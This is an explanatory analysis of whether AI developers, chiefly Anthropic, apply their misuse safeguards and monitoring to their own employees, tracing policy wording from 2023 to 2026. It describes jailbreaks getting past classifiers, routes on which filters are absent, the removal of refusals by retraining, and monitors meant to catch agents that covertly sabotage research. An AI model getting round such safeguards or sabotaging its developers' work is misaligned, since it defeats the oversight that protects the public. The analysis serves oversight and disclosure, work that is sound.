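# What AI developers say about applying release safeguards to their own staff

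## Release safeguards and how staff use differs from public use

Release safeguards are the protections against misuse that companies building large AI models put around each public model. The companies train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on what users type and what the model answers, publish rules of use, watch accounts for abuse, and protect the files that make up the model. Their own employees also use the models, sometimes months before the public does and often through different software. A coverage statement is a public statement in which a developer says or implies that its release safeguards also cover these employees. Some developers have made such statements. The question of whether the safeguards cover employees arises at every large developer, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

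An employee using the public product can be subject to every safeguard that applies to customers, but may be subject to almost none when working directly with a research model. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement about whether safeguards cover staff unless they know which safeguard it refers to and how the employee reaches the model.

### The layers around a released model

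Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed account of its layers of safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the design, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds test results. Both describe the company's own work at one date, and other developers may arrange their layers differently.

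Before release, developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic does this with human feedback and a constitution, a written set of principles for Claude's behaviour. The training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned, so any copy of those weights includes its effects. Users can get round the refusals fairly easily with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its protections. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that widely known jailbreaks worked against the refusals of most models then available.

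Misuse classifiers address that weakness. A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones, in this case during the conversation. To build its classifiers, Anthropic first sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and plainly permissible. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained language models on them. The first version covered only biological weapons. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the category definitions for a later model and retrained the classifier so that fewer harmless biology questions would trigger it, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

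The test results are encouraging. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

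A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what users may do with a model. It gives the developer grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but it does not block any use by itself.

A developer has to notice a breach before it can act against a customer, so it monitors accounts. Within the limits of its retention and privacy rules, Anthropic runs classifiers over past conversations that are slower and more accurate than its real-time ones. These can find breaches that the real-time classifiers missed, though too late to stop the answer. Staff can then suspend the account, fix the classifier or, in serious cases, go to the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. An Associated Press story on the findings, carried by WDBO (2026), mentioned unnamed actors who had tried to use the models for research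 that could have led to biological weapons.

Access controls determine who can use which version of a model, and with what restrictions. Some legitimate scientific work is hard for a classifier to distinguish from weapons work, so Anthropic lets certain customers use models without the real-time filters. It vets these customers manually, checking that each organisation is genuine, has adequate security and has followed the usage policy.

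The last layer protects the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters and monitors. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls against theft. One requires employees who need the weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft in progress.

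### One dangerous request from a member of the public

Suppose a customer with an ordinary account, which gives no access to the model's weights, asks Claude for step-by-step help in producing a dangerous pathogen. A classifier checks the prompt and blocks the exchange if it detects the subject. The customer may get past the classifier by disguising the question, but the model is still likely to decline because it has been trained to refuse such requests. If the model begins to answer, another classifier can cut off the output. Monitoring may flag the conversation later, and staff may close the account.

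The customer also has to get past the safeguards many times. Anthropic assumes that a person with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and each layer could block any of those requests. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough. Jailbreaks also tend to make the answers worse. Anthropic scored answers against a checklist of technical details and compared jailbroken answers with those from a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. On one of the eight challenge questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 6.0, against 9.6 for the helpful-only model. Part of that gap arises because participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score.

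When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate variations on it and retrain the classifier. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The company forecast that an effective, publicly known jailbreak that works across the whole subject would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

### The same request from an employee

Which safeguards apply to an employee depends on where each one is implemented. Refusal training is part of the model's weights. Classifiers and logging usually run in the service that sends prompts to the model and returns its answers, so an engineer can turn them off in one service and leave them on in another. Usage policies and bans apply to accounts.

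An employee who uses the public app with an ordinary account faces the same classifiers, refusals and monitoring as a customer. An account with staff privileges would be an exception. A ban would matter less to an employee who can reach the model in other ways, although the company can also dismiss them. The public app gives access only to models the company has already released.

Developers also run internal interfaces, such as chat tools, coding agents and APIs. An interface that serves the released model keeps the model's refusal training but may lack the classifiers and logs. Anthropic has disclosed a similar case, though most of the people affected were contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a single setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the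 recording of flagged traffic on the platforms where people rate Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

Safeguards on staff use have also had gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some internal use therefore remained outside this monitoring. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

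With direct access, a researcher bypasses the product by loading a model onto the company's computers and querying it there. No classifier runs unless someone adds one, and records exist only if the computing system keeps them. The model may also lack refusal training, since it can be a copy saved partway through training or a helpful-only model. Someone who can train the model further can also remove the refusals, and Anthropic noted in its policy in 2025 that this was likely to be easy.

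The remaining safeguard on this route is the security around the weights, which controls access. A colleague checks the stated reason for a session before approving it, but the approval does not screen the questions that follow. In the security standard it adopted in 2025, Anthropic undertook to protect the weights from "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process them. It classed employees who had such access, or could request it, as "sophisticated" insiders and declared them out of scope, though it said at the time that it would keep improving its defences against them.

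A company can thus leave out different layers on different routes, though any particular company may have closed some of the gaps.

| Layer | Employee on the public product | Employee on an internal interface | Employee with direct access to a research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Present if the interface serves the released model | Can be absent |
| Misuse classifiers | Present, unless the account has an exemption | Can be absent | Absent unless someone adds them |
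| Usage policy | Applies | Internal rules may replace it | Internal rules may replace it |
| Account monitoring and bans | Present | Can be absent or partial | Can be absent |
| Access controls | Limit the user to released models | Depend on staff permissions | Depend on staff permissions |
| Weight security | Present | Present | Present, but governs entry only |

### Why the difference matters

Staff get models before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Some models may stay internal indefinitely. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than its strongest released model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has no plans to release it. If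 a company prepares its classifiers and tests for a launch, they may not be ready when staff start using the model.

Staff may also get less restricted variants. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) write that internal systems often run with reduced safeguards and expanded capabilities, citing helpful-only models in research as an example. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this practice substantially increases the potential for misuse. Companies have reasons to let it continue. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and that fear of public embarrassment, which pushes companies to protect released products, is weaker when only colleagues use the model.

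Finally, an employee may be malicious, or someone else may be using the employee's account. Anthropic lists phishing, malware, stolen devices and coercion of staff among the attacks it prepares for. An outsider who takes over a researcher's account gets the same access the researcher had, with the same safeguards missing.

### The argument for treating staff differently

The main argument for treating employees differently from the public is that the developer knows who they are and has vetted them. They are also far fewer than the millions who use a popular product, and their contracts allow the company to dismiss or sue anyone who abuses a model. Some employees need the material that the filters block, because a researcher who tests whether a classifier catches weapons advice has to produce some. Anthropic already accepts much of this reasoning for customers when it exempts organisations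 it has vetted.

Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic required more than vetting before it could share a less protected model with trusted users. Other controls had to give equivalent assurance, and these could include secure access, monitoring, retained logs and an incident procedure as well as vetting. An employee's contract is also not enough by itself. It deters an employee who expects to be caught, but without logs the company may never detect a breach, and the contract does not bind someone who steals the employee's password.

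The group also isn't always small or well vetted. Anthropic's internal-use setting applied to roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had screened them, and Anthropic judged the screening at many of those vendors inadequate. The reply can justify exempting some employees from a blocking filter, but it gives much less support to leaving their use unrecorded.

### Internal governance since 2025

In their April 2025 report, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of the internal use of highly advanced AI systems "appears absent". They called their comparison of internal and public systems speculative, and acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies ran internal models with incomplete guardrails. They argued that any safeguard could in theory be missing, because a company can use a model internally at any stage of its development. Their main scenarios concerned AI systems that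 covertly pursue their own goals and companies that gather power unobserved, rather than misuse by a rogue employee, but two of their proposals directly concern staff use: tiered rules on who may use an internal system and for what, and a dedicated board to oversee such use.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed automatic monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, among its safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes a further goal from the company's August report, to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". He thinks Anthropic is not close to meeting all of its goals of this kind. Some American states have passed laws requiring disclosures about internal use.

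For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made a first outside assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They assessed whether agents might operate without human knowledge, not what happens when an employee asks for something dangerous. Developers still had no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

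## How to read a statement that safeguards cover employees

A coverage statement may be a single sentence in a policy or a blog post. To work out what it promises, a reader can ask which safeguard applies, to which model variants, people and routes of access, from what date or level of capability, and how binding the wording is. Model variants are versions of the same model, such as an unreleased checkpoint, a helpful-only copy or the public release.

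The table gives a vague and a precise wording for each question. All twelve are invented.

| Question | Vague wording (invented) | Precise wording (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard? | "Our safeguards apply to employees as well as customers." | "The biology and hacking classifiers that block customers' requests also block employees' requests." |
| Which model variants? | "We protect our models wherever people use them." | "Classifiers run on every model staff can query, including unreleased checkpoints and helpful-only models." |
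| Which people? | "Everyone here works under the same rules." | "Classifiers cover employees, contractors and the agents they run, except for 40 people who test our biology safeguards." |
| Which route of access? | "We filter staff use of our models." | "Classifiers run on our chat tool, coding agent and internal API, but not when a researcher loads a model directly." |
| From when? | "We extend protections to internal use as capabilities grow." | "Since 1 March 2026 we have switched on a new model's classifiers before giving any employee access." |
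| How binding? | "We aim to hold internal use to a high standard." | "We will not give anyone unfiltered access without written approval from the head of security." |

### What the six questions settle

The word "safeguards" is too broad to be very informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes filters and classifiers from access controls, so a company that only restricts access can truthfully say that its safeguards apply to staff. A statement that classifiers cover employees is also incomplete unless it specifies what they detect. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company designs its classifiers to detect specific types of policy violation. A developer could therefore filter employees' questions about pathogens but not their questions about hacking.

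Researchers define internal models differently, and whether a statement about model variants is true can depend on the definition. Stix and colleagues mean systems that are available only inside the company that built them, so a promise about "all internal models" would leave out a released model that staff run with its filters off. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also counts released models when staff use them with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* counts any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. That definition would not cover an employee asking an unfiltered model about nerve agents out of curiosity. A company can avoid this ambiguity by listing the variants its statement covers.

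A statement about "employees" may leave out contractors, who can have similar access while working for an outside vendor. It may also leave out AI agents. An engineer types one request to a coding agent, which may then send hundreds of prompts of its own. A classifier that checks only the engineer's request misses most of the traffic. Researchers need a separate mention because their work often gives them a reason to ask for an exemption from a safeguard. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, and how many can use model versions with reduced filters.

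It lists three types of access: sending prompts through an API, fine-tuning a model (training it further), and handling the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. One researcher might use all three in a day, so a company with classifiers only on its API could say that the classifiers cover every researcher and still leave much of the researchers' work unfiltered.

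The date a safeguard takes effect matters because staff have a model for weeks or months before its launch. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this period was at least six weeks. Some commitments start only at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's published safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed developers about internal use. One answer they could choose was that the company did not yet log internal use but had an official written plan to start once models reached a specified threshold. Such a plan is a real commitment, but it covers nobody until a model reaches the threshold.

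The verb shows how firmly the company has committed. "We will" commits the company to an act that outsiders can later compare with what it did. "We aim to" expresses an intention, so the company can fall short without having said anything false. "We may" leaves the company free to act or not. The present tense, as in "classifiers apply to staff", describes the practice at the time of publication and doesn't commit the company to continuing it.

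A policy that defines its terms to include employees is easy to misread. One version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described its deployment standards as measures for safe use by both customers and employees. That definition brings staff within the scope of the standards, but the reader still has to check what each measure requires. If a measure says only that the company "may" filter requests, the company hasn't committed to filtering requests from either group.

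A precise statement can look worse than a vague one. The invented company that admits to 40 exempt testers has disclosed far more than the one that says "everyone" follows the same rules, but it sounds less careful. Companies also have a security reason to withhold some details. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies send regulators information about insider threats in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could exploit a description of the monitoring. This is a good reason not to disclose what triggers an alert, but a weaker one for not saying whether classifiers cover staff at all, because an employee can often find that out by using the tools.

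### Safeguards that never read an employee's question

Readers most often confuse safeguards that address different dangers. Suppose a company announces that "internal use is safeguarded" (another invented wording). This can be true because the company secures the weights, tests each model before staff receive it, or monitors its agents. The company could do all three without running a misuse classifier on employees' requests.

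Securing a model's weights protects against theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) treats theft as a separate risk from misuse by a developer's own employees. An employee who can already get dangerous instructions by querying the model does not need to steal it.

Testing before internal release assesses the model at one point in time. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview widely to its staff, it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A good result is evidence that the model won't sabotage the company's work, but it doesn't stop an employee from asking for help with a weapon a month later. A test of dangerous knowledge might show that the model could provide that help.

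Agent monitoring is the easiest to mistake for a misuse filter, because it involves one AI model reading another's activity. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how it works. Separate models read transcripts of agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers then decide whether it is concerning. The main worry is a misaligned agent, for example one that sabotages research into the risks of AI. If an employee asks how to make a pathogen and the model explains it, the model has done what the employee wanted, so a monitor built to find disobedient agents may not flag the exchange. A company can also tell its monitor to look for misuse, so a reader needs to know what the monitor looks for and whether it reads ordinary chats as well as agents' work.

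The timing also differs, because GovAI is describing review after the employee already has the answer. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything concerning. A stronger version would apply real-time controls to all internal use, which could intervene in the most urgent cases. The argument applies even to a company that fully trusts its employees, because it is largely about what the AI might do. Real-time controls could also stop an employee from getting a dangerous answer, if someone designed them to recognise one.

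*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks for separate arguments about AI systems that misbehave on their own and about rogue insiders. The Future of Life Institute's survey also let companies report real-time protections against misuse, limits on access to helpful-only models, and logs kept for at least 30 days as separate items. A company could truthfully report the access limits and the logs but have no system that reads employees' requests as they come in.

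These other measures do reduce the risk from employees. Access limits shrink the group that could misuse a model, and logs may deter people who expect someone to read them.

### Three ways to count coverage

Even when a company names the safeguard, "covered" can refer to staff, to their queries, or only to their dangerous queries. In an invented example, a developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 1,900 use models behind misuse classifiers and 100 use models without them. In one month, staff send 1,000,000 queries, of which 1,000 concern dangerous subjects. The 100 people without classifiers send 400,000 of the queries, including 900 of the dangerous ones.

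| What the company counts | Total | Behind classifiers | Without classifiers | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| All queries | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| Queries on dangerous subjects | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The company could truthfully say that "nearly all staff are covered". That statement counts only people, so it would be true whether classifiers read every dangerous query or none. The share of staff covered differs from the share of queries covered because the 100 staff who are not covered send more queries, and more dangerous ones, than their colleagues. Each sends 4,000 queries a month on average, against about 316 for everyone else. They also send nine dangerous queries each, while the other staff send about one for every 19 people.

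Counting all queries instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Only one query in 1,000 is dangerous here, so a company could run classifiers on 99.9% of its traffic and leave out every dangerous query. The rarer dangerous queries are, the less a reader can learn about them from an overall percentage. "Covered" also means only that a classifier runs on the query, and it may fail to detect the danger.

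Low coverage of dangerous queries may reflect legitimate testing rather than carelessness. The 100 people may include the team that tests the classifiers, and that team may also need an unfiltered model to see what an attacker could get if the filters failed. Suppose that 880 of their 900 dangerous queries belong to planned tests, and that none of the 100 dangerous queries from other staff do. That leaves 120 dangerous queries with no testing purpose, and classifiers check 100 of them, or 83%. The other 20 are the concern, and the company can find them only if its records show which queries belonged to a test.

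Figures from two developers suggest that testing can account for much of the flagged activity inside a company. After Anthropic found that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, it searched the affected conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reported that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and that all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The count does not show what Anthropic's own teams were doing in their 757 transcripts, so they should not all be attributed to testing. At OpenAI, a system that monitors internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from internal red-teaming, according to IT Brief UK. That system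 looks for misaligned agents, so its alerts are only indirect evidence about what employees ask. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves.

Existing disclosure proposals would give readers some of the numbers they need. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends disclosing headcounts that would show how many people can work with reduced filters. GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which would reveal any heavily used type that goes unmonitored. Neither number would show what share of dangerous queries passes through a classifier.

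To calculate that share, a company has to find the dangerous queries on its unfiltered routes as well. It could run a classifier there that records what it detects without blocking anything, so that testers could keep working. If it has kept the transcripts, it could also search old conversations, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period.

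## What Anthropic has stated

Anthropic has written about misuse by its own staff since 2023, mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Its oldest and clearest promise was to run automated misuse detection on internal use as well as on customers' use. Anthropic removed that wording in 2024, before it had put any model in the class that would trigger the promise. The definition it introduced that year, which describes internal users as "our employees", commits the company to less than the earlier promise did, although it sounds broader.

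### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels require stronger safeguards. Claude 2, a current model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

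In the policy, Anthropic separated the risks of using a model, which it called deployment risks, from the risks of merely possessing one. The deployment risks included "misuse by internal users (compromised or malicious)". A compromised user could be an employee acting under outside pressure, or one whose account an attacker has taken over.

For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised to use classifiers "or similar technologies" to detect customers' attempts at catastrophic misuse, and said this detection "will also apply for internal usage within Anthropic or its distribution partners". The company would log every prompt and answer from internal use and keep them for at least 30 days, even when it used them for training. It would monitor the logs for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world, and respond promptly to alarms.

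Few coverage statements are as specific as this one, which identifies the kind of safeguard that applies and counts research as internal use. But Anthropic promised only to detect misuse, so a classifier that flags an employee's request and lets the answer through would satisfy the promise.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 deployment measures to any output from an ASL-3 model, whether produced "externally or internally". One measure was a red-teaming test, which a model passed only if world-class experts spent at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic without getting seriously useful help. Read literally, the rule barred staff from using an ASL-3 model until it passed this test. The rule was also circular, because Anthropic counted red-teaming itself as an internal use.

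The commitments for ASL-2 models were weaker. Anthropic reported running a classifier on Claude.ai, its API and its distribution partners' services, but did not list internal tools. In a footnote, it kept the option of switching this tooling off in a very few low-risk cases that "actively involve Anthropic personnel".

The ASL-3 promise never took effect, because all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 when it replaced the policy in October 2024. It first released a model under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic's review of the policy's first year found four shortfalls, all in how it had tested its models. The review could not have found a breach of the internal controls, because they did not yet apply to any model.

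### What changed in October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, introduced the definition that names employees. It described the Deployment Standards as measures to ensure safe use by customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)". The policy's changelog lists no change to the definition in version 2.1, of March 2025. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), which was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, repeats the definition word for word.

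Version 2.0 also dropped the 2023 passage on internal usage controls. Anthropic said it had made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so it could adapt its safeguards more flexibly. According to the changelog, systems open to general access would still have to pass intensive red-teaming, but Anthropic would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring" for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

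The 2023 policy put staff under the same automated detection as customers, and the 2024 policy gave them a separate rule. The new rule was more workable, since researchers could test a dangerous model without first proving that nobody could misuse it. It was also vaguer, because "monitoring" could mean a classifier that reads every prompt or a weekly check of who has logged in.

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards on the same day and called them non-binding. They are still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). "General access" to its models, for example through Claude.ai and the API, would come with the standard safeguards, which the company would adjust for uses such as safety testing. For security, it planned to give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights" and to set up a programme that encourages staff to report insider risks. Such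 tools would close off direct access to the weights, the route on which an employee has the fewest safeguards. The plans leave open whether the tools themselves would filter an employee's questions.

### Whether the definition requires classifiers for staff

Version 2.2 arguably required Anthropic to run misuse classifiers on its employees' use of its models. Its Deployment Standards were meant to ensure safe use by employees as well as customers, and all of Anthropic's models had to meet at least the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, which included automated misuse detection.

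At ASL-3 the argument fails because the definition gives only the purpose of the standards. The requirements are in a list of seven criteria, which cover threat modelling, layered defences, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, trusted users and third-party environments. None mentions employees or classifiers. The red-teaming criterion applies to "generally accessible systems", which excludes tools that only staff can use. The trusted-user criterion allows reduced safeguards if other controls give equivalent assurance. The changelog groups internal use with trusted users, so Anthropic could switch off classifiers for employees and still meet the standard.

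The argument is stronger for the ASL-2 standard, which calls for automated detection and enforcement without limiting them to particular interfaces. The standard mentions staff only in an exception that lets Anthropic switch off its fine-tuning protections in a few extremely low-risk cases involving company personnel. This exception implies that the protections would otherwise apply to staff, at least when they fine-tune a model through one of the company's products. It is weaker evidence that protections apply when an engineer types a question into an internal chat tool.

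Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. An outsider who prefers the broader reading therefore cannot hold the company to it.

Version 2.2 is best read as requiring Anthropic to have some controls on staff use of ASL-3 models. These controls could include classifiers but did not have to.

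Anthropic also considered its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights, sufficient for it to continue training a model "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". Researchers could therefore be working on a dangerous model before the classifiers meant to prevent its misuse were finished. If Anthropic did not release a model publicly, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them.

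### Whom the ASL-3 reports of May 2025 address

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it published its interpretation of the standard in a safeguards report. Anthropic acknowledged that there were several reasonable interpretations. It chose to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to put significant obstacles in the way of those uses.

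The report considers seven ways a person might get that help, and none of them is an employee asking an unfiltered internal model. Three of the seven involve a jailbreak that works across the whole subject: one that is publicly known, one the person discovers, and one the person gets privately from someone else. The person might also exploit an exemption that Anthropic has given a trusted customer, steal the weights, use an unprotected copy that someone else stole and spread, or piece together dangerous help from questions that look harmless.

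That employee would not need a jailbreak, so most of the report's evidence does not apply to this case. In one automated test, for example, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of harmful biology questions that testers had disguised with known jailbreaks. That is an impressive result for the public product, but it is irrelevant wherever the classifiers do not run.

In a footnote to the report, Anthropic says it would consider a classifier outage in which harmful questions were answered worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. An internal tool without classifiers is always in the same state as during such an outage, although it has far fewer users and the company knows who they are.

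Anthropic promised to keep testing whether its safeguards performed consistently "across product surfaces", meaning the different services through which people use its models. This phrase does not clearly include internal tools, such as the platforms on which contractors rated Claude's answers. Those platforms ran without the biological-weapons filters until April 2026.

In the companion report on activating the protections, Anthropic matched its measures to the seven criteria. Under trusted users, it listed access controls for vetted outside organisations. It described no equivalent for its own staff, even though its changelog had promised access controls and monitoring for internal use. The published safeguards report is redacted, and the company keeps the details of its threat models internal, so it may have had such controls, or assessed misuse by employees, without publishing this.

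The activation report does discuss insiders in its part on security, where the danger is theft of the weights. Anthropic narrowed its security commitment in the same month. Before version 2.2, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any insiders it classed as "sophisticated" because they could access the weights.

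Anthropic's reason, according to the changelog, is that its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people with access to unguarded models, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore do not change the risk significantly. This is persuasive if the risk depends mainly on how many people can get dangerous help, but less so for a single employee with laboratory skills, who might do great harm alone. Neither the two reports nor the changelog extends the argument to employees who misuse a model without stealing it, which is the danger Anthropic had named in 2023.

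### The 2026 policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The new version introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks of the company's deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) appear in the contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only in the title of an appendix, "Notes on ASLs".

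The employee definition belonged to the policy's older structure, so it may no longer apply. The company's summaries of its later revisions do not mention any change in the treatment of staff. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and confirmed that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 dealt with outside review, and version 3.3 mainly with the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The phrase "internal users (i.e., our employees)" comes from versions 2.0 to 2.2.

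Anthropic also describes the policy's status differently now. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has called it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The word "commitment" gave readers more reason to expect that Anthropic would keep to the policy.

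Legal duties now have a document of their own, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, Anthropic (2026) describes the framework as its means of complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers four kinds of threat from its most advanced models:

- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
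- sabotage by AI and loss of control over it
- harmful manipulation

It also covers protecting the weights and responding to safety incidents. An employee could pose some of these threats and be the victim of others, but Anthropic's summary does not separate staff use from customer use.

In a passage on child safety in the hub, Anthropic also writes that its releases typically begin with "Internal testing with employees only", continue with selected customers and end with general availability. The passage does not specify which safeguards are running when employees start testing.

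### Staff misuse and model misbehaviour

In 2023 Anthropic planned to search the same logs for harmful use by people and for unexpected actions by AI systems. Later versions of the policy treated these dangers separately. Under version 2.2, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons triggered both the deployment and the security standard. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher triggered the security standard and required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of models "pursuing misaligned goals". It did not trigger the deployment standard, so a model could become able to do much of the company's research without any new requirement to prevent staff from misusing it.

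Much of what Anthropic published about its internal models in 2026 concerns misbehaviour by the models themselves. In February it released a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was increasingly struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold. The promise addresses the risk that a model works against the company, which is a different problem from an employee using an obedient model to do harm.

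The 24-hour alignment test of Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that Anthropic treats wide internal release as a decision that needs its own safety check. But it does not replace the red-teaming that Anthropic planned in 2023, which would have tested whether people could get dangerous help from the model with its protections running.

Monitoring could address both dangers if it checks for both. By August 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of Claude Code and "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents.

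Anthropic's August report comes closest to a statement about misuse by staff. It sets a goal of having AI search development logs for "concerning behavior by insiders". This revives part of the 2023 promise in a weaker form, since the 2023 policy used "will" rather than stating a goal. The new goal also covers only critical development work, while the 2023 policy covered all internal use of ASL-3 models. An employee's private question about pathogens in a chat tool might not count as development work.

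Risk Reports may still become the best source on staff use. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months and intends them to cover the models' abilities, threat models, and the safeguards in use. It sends them to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.

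### How far the wording binds the company

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The company also promised that an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would cover only that. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written its safeguards report without judging whether the safeguards worked on staff.

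Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. In March 2026, Anthropic posted new reporting rules that add channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Vague commitments make these rules less useful. Under the 2023 wording, an engineer who found an ASL-3 model running on an internal tool with no misuse detection could have reported a clear breach. Under version 2.2, the same engineer would first have to find out whether other controls gave equivalent assurance.

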